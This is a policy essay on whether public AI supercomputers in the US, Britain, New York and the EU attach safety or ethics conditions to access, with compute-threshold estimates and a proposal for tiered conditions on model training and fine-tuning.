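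Some hosts can inspect what users do and store on their computers. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of NLR, a US Energy Department laboratory in Colorado, gives users no expectation of privacy and lets staff monitor all activity and open any file without consent. That access would help staff find virus genomes or stolen passwords, but it would help much less with model weights. Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its weights, and a user could hide the files by encrypting or renaming them.

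Bristol can halt a program to protect its legitimate interests, the machine or other users' work. It can end a user's access if their use poses a security risk to the system "or any third party". A model that breaks into networks might count as such a risk, although the clause was probably meant for ordinary hacking.

The last chance to intervene comes when the group copies its model off the machine. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. The center could notice a transfer of that size and can limit its speed, but it could not tell from the size alone whether the files held a model or a data set. Under the present terms, it would also have little reason to object, since users of Isambard-AI agree to share their useful results with the public.

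### What the access terms require

NAIRR is an NSF-led program that gives American academics computing power. Its first call for projects, which the NAIRR Pilot issued in 2024, favored work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing models and making them harder to attack. Reviewers judged proposals on their fit with that theme, feasibility, readiness, computing needs and the team's experience, but not on whether the project might be dangerous. Project leaders had to send short updates after one month and three months, then a final report, and all results had to be "open and publishable".

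By the next call, safety had become part of just one of thirteen focus areas. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from one of the national laboratories that provide computing power, lists AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as a single item, alongside areas such as farming, cancer and advanced manufacturing.

The terms users accept mostly concern honest and secure use. Several of the academic machines in the pilot also serve ACCESS, an NSF-funded program that allocates supercomputer time. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires users to keep to the goals in their allocation request and to reaffirm the rules every year. It also lets the host suspend users.

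The federal task force that designed NAIRR had wanted more ethical oversight. Its report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), recommended that an ethics board help write criteria for judging proposals, that every user take training each year, and that a public register describe each project's team, data and methods. The task force was mainly concerned with privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, though the board would also have advised on "AI risks and blind spots". With six to eight members and as few as two meetings a year, the board could have set standards but could hardly have examined hundreds of projects itself.

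When the NAIRR pilot began, Axios (2024) reported plans for an outside ethics committee to help vet the data sets that NAIRR supplies. This vetting would not reveal what users do with their own data.

Empire AI, a computing center shared by universities in New York State, leaves ethical standards to its members. Users must follow the ethical and scientific standards of their own institution and work only on approved activities, according to Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources*. The center can suspend a user at any time without notice. It also requires a brief report within a month after an allocation ends, and projects that don't send one cannot get another allocation. This is an easy way to make people report, but the report is due after the group has finished its work and perhaps released its model.

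Britain's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, comes closest to a safety condition, because applicants must explain how they will manage ethical problems and reviewers score the answer. Its other terms are weaker than they look. Users must comply with the EU AI Act where it is relevant, but the act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant that paid for the machine, makes the university and its funder jointly responsible for identifying ethical issues and getting approval before work begins, but its definitions limit this duty to building and running Isambard-AI and expressly exclude users' research.

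The European Union's AI Factories offer companies and scientists free time on public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU, which runs the program, has three levels of access for companies. At the lowest, it promises a decision within two working days after checks on eligibility and technical fit (EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025)). Larger requests get more scrutiny, but even in its call for scientific projects, which has a stated focus on "ethical" AI, EuroHPC JU judges proposals on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on quality of implementation (EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025)).

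Afterward, users generally have to credit the machine, help publicize the work and submit a report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. In an earlier call for AI projects, applicants also promised not to use their results for military purposes, and a missing final report could count against later proposals from anyone in the research group (EuroHPC JU, 2024).

| Public resource | Who considers ethics or hazards before access | Terms beyond lawful use, research integrity and security |
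|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Nobody, under the first call's criteria | Preference for safety projects in the first call |
| Empire AI | The user's own university | None |
| AI Research Resource | Other applicants, under one of four criteria | A scored plan for ethical and responsible research |
| AI Factories | Nobody, under the main criteria | No military use of results, in the 2024 call |

None of these terms requires testing a finished model for dangerous abilities or protecting its weights from theft. The Colorado laboratory has the clearest ban on a hazard, forbidding the use of its machines to design nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Few academics would knowingly break that rule, and it would not cover a model intended for medicine.

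### How large a model could a public machine train?

Recent laws on advanced AI apply above a certain amount of training computation, which legislators use as a rough sign of how capable a model will be. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models is 10²⁶.

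An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40 percent of that speed is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds. A thousand such chips would therefore perform:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ operations

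That is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. It is also the amount the software group requested, since running 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU hours. The same calculation can roughly estimate the size of other public allocations.

| Allocation | GPU hours | Operations at 40% utilization | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that Britain's entry-level route offers | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.1% |
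| Most that the AI Factories' middle level offers | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Most for one project in Britain's 2026 open call | 1.4 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| All the time available in that call | 8 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 115% |

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of this class, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. A project using all of them would cross the European threshold after about 53 days and the Californian threshold after nearly 18 months. No funder is likely to give a single group the country's most powerful public computer for that long.

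A condition with the same trigger as these laws would therefore cover almost no academic project. Lowering the trigger to 10²³ operations would cover projects using more than roughly 70,000 GPU hours. That includes most of the range applicants can request in the British call, so safety reviewers would spend much of their time on models of plasma and batteries.

Size is a better trigger for the much larger machines the European Union is planning. A Council of the EU (2025) draft describes the best AI Factories, with up to 25,000 advanced processors, as capable of developing only "middle-range" models. The planned AI gigafactories would have around 100,000. A developer using all of them for a month at the same 40 percent utilization would reach 10²⁶ operations, and a public host would have good reason to demand the precautions the law expects of a frontier developer.

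Users could also split a large training run between hosts, for example by training a model for a month on one machine, saving it and continuing on another. Each host would see only its own part. To enforce a size limit, hosts would have to ask how much training the model had already received and share their records.

### Triggers for small projects

Researchers often start from a model that someone else has trained and train it a little further on examples of the task they care about. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs very little computing. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight in the model and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens would then take:

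6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

About 29 hours on one H100-class chip, running at 40 percent of its top speed, could be enough to remove a model's safeguards or make it noticeably better at a dangerous task. That is less than 0.3 percent of the maximum available through Britain's entry-level route to public computing power. Most of the model's ability would have come from the original developer's far larger training run.

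Adding the original training to the total would not solve the problem. Anyone who fine-tuned a very large public model would then exceed the threshold, including a student teaching it to summarize court cases. European Commission guidance avoids this by generally treating someone who modifies a general-purpose model as responsible for the new version only if the changes used more than a third as much computation as the original training. The fine-tuning above would use far less than that.

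Biology models also stay under the legal thresholds. Evo 2, one of the largest, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, close to the maximum for one project in the British call. As with the flu model in the previous section, the training data is a better guide to the hazard than the amount of computing.

The NAIRR task force wanted larger requests to get more scrutiny. Staff would have approved requests for up to about $1,000 of computing time in less than two weeks, and outside experts would have judged larger ones. This is a sensible way to protect a scarce resource, but as a safety rule it would let through the cheap projects most likely to turn an existing model to harmful use. The AI Factories also give larger requests more scrutiny.

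A host could instead ask every applicant, whatever the size of the request:

- which existing model, if any, the project starts from;
- whether the training data includes dangerous pathogens, working attack software or similar material;
- whether the project aims to weaken a model's safeguards or increase a listed hazardous ability.

Answering would take a few minutes. Hosts could check some of the answers, because a copy of a well-known public model is easy to recognize by its files unless someone has altered them. Hosts would still rely mainly on users' honesty, but a false answer would give them clear grounds to close the account.

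### Public resources for companies

Frontier developers need land, electricity and permits, but not free time on an academic supercomputer. President Biden tried to use these needs as leverage in Executive Order 14141, which he signed on January 14, 2025. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build and run large AI data centers at their own expense, aiming to have them running by the end of 2027.

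Companies that leased a site would have had to meet government security standards, including for protecting model weights, and help evaluate the national security risks of models developed there. They would also have had to add enough new clean power to the grid to match what they used. The federal government would have been offering something scarce even for very rich companies. But the safety terms applied only to work at the site, so a developer could have trained its most worrying model in another data center.

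President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318, before anyone learned how companies would respond. No lease under the original terms is known. The new order also opened federal land to data centers and sped up their permits, but it had no comparable safety terms. Biden's conditions lasted six months because they were based on an executive order alone.

Congress put a stronger condition on the CHIPS and Science Act's subsidies for semiconductor factories in the United States. A company that accepts the money must agree not to materially expand advanced chip manufacturing in China or a few other countries of concern for ten years. The Commerce Department's 2023 rule defines a material expansion as an increase of more than 5 percent in a plant's capacity, and sets looser limits for older types of chip. The department can reclaim the entire subsidy if a company breaks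 this agreement or engages in certain joint research or technology licensing with foreign entities of concern.

This institution-wide condition covers even factories that the company builds abroad with its own money. Samsung and TSMC both make chips in China, but they still accepted awards of up to $4.7 billion and $6.6 billion. Subsidies of that size can evidently persuade rich companies to accept limits on their private investments.

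It is much harder to tell whether the limits changed what the companies built. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the equipment that advanced Chinese chip plants need, so a company that did not expand there may have been unable to. No company is known to have repaid a subsidy for expanding in China, but this may be because recipients obeyed the rule or because they were not planning to expand there anyway.

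A later deal can also remove repayment clauses. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, mostly in exchange for subsidies not yet paid. Intel said the deal would remove the repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion the company had already received. The deal's effect on the limit on China, which the statute requires, is less clear.

Conditions for AI developers would be harder to write, because nobody can measure how careful a developer is as well as Commerce Department officials can measure a chip plant's capacity. Congress could still attach specific duties, such as outside testing before release and protection of model weights at every site the company runs, to a large enough benefit. A developer that urgently needed a power connection might accept terms it would refuse for a research grant.

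### Making access conditional

The *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a bill in Congress that did not become law, would have given NAIRR a legal basis and a real safety condition. NSF's program office would have had to set requirements on privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and security, review applications against them, and audit research that used the resource. It would also have had to reserve "a significant percentage" of computing time for projects mainly about these subjects and favor those projects when demand exceeded supply. The bill let the office decide what safety meant and when an audit was necessary, so much would have depended on the office's staff.

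The most serious objection to such conditions is that users can go elsewhere. If a commercial cloud charges $3 an hour for a suitable chip, the 29-hour fine-tuning run costs less than $100. Nobody who wants to keep such a run secret would apply for public computing time. A public host can therefore do little to stop a determined person from running a small, dangerous project. It has more influence over honest researchers who have overlooked a hazard, and over projects too expensive to move.

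The value of access matters a lot for those expensive projects. At the same price, 720,000 GPU hours would cost more than $2 million. A group would probably accept 40 hours of extra paperwork and a month of testing for that much computing time, but not for an allocation worth $3,000. A funder that wants to attach demanding terms should therefore offer large, dependable allocations. Britain's terms are less attractive because officials may pause a project's access for urgent national work, though they promise as much notice as possible.

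Public computers are already oversubscribed, so a large allocation to one group means smaller ones for others. A government could justify this more easily if it wanted that group's research anyway.

Critics can also object that safety terms would burden academics, who train small models, while the companies that train the largest ones avoided the terms entirely. This is a good argument against a long questionnaire for everybody. Tiered conditions would answer most of it:

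1. Most projects would answer the short questions about their starting model, data and aims, and then proceed as they do now.
2. If an answer raised a concern, a specialist would review the project before it started. The group would keep its model on the machine until someone had tested it.
3. Very large training runs, of the kind that a gigafactory could support, would also need a written safety plan and outside testing at agreed points during training.

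The second tier would apply to few projects if the list of hazards were narrow. Most computing centers could not run it alone, because their staff know how to operate a supercomputer but not how to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Several centers could share a panel, and those in Britain could turn to the government's AI Security Institute, which already tests advanced models.

The host could keep a model on the machine until it passes a test. This would use the host's strongest advantage over a grant agency, which usually cannot stop a group from posting its model's weights online. As with grants, the host would have to reconcile this condition with rules that require open results and, in the United States, with the legal limits on delaying publication.

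Badly written terms could also shut out safety researchers, who often have to work with hazards. Some existing rules already make this work difficult. The Colorado laboratory forbids users to intentionally introduce or use malicious software on its machines, and it states no exception for research. Testing whether a model can produce working attack code might break that rule even if the code never left an isolated part of the machine.

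Bristol's rules on terrorist material offer a better template. They ban activity intended to radicalize people but let researchers with a legitimate reason handle such material if a research ethics committee approves it in advance and the researchers notify the center. A similar route for hazardous AI research would let a team state openly that it planned to build a deceptive model, agree on how to contain it and then proceed.

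Safety teams would need quick approval to test models. EuroHPC JU aims to approve medium-sized allocations for small companies and start-ups within four working days (*Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). If a safety team had to wait three months for permission to test a model that anyone could rent the same day, it would use a commercial cloud or choose another subject. Hosts could give these teams priority, as the CREATE AI Act would have done, and approve a standard set of tests once so that teams did not have to justify each experiment.
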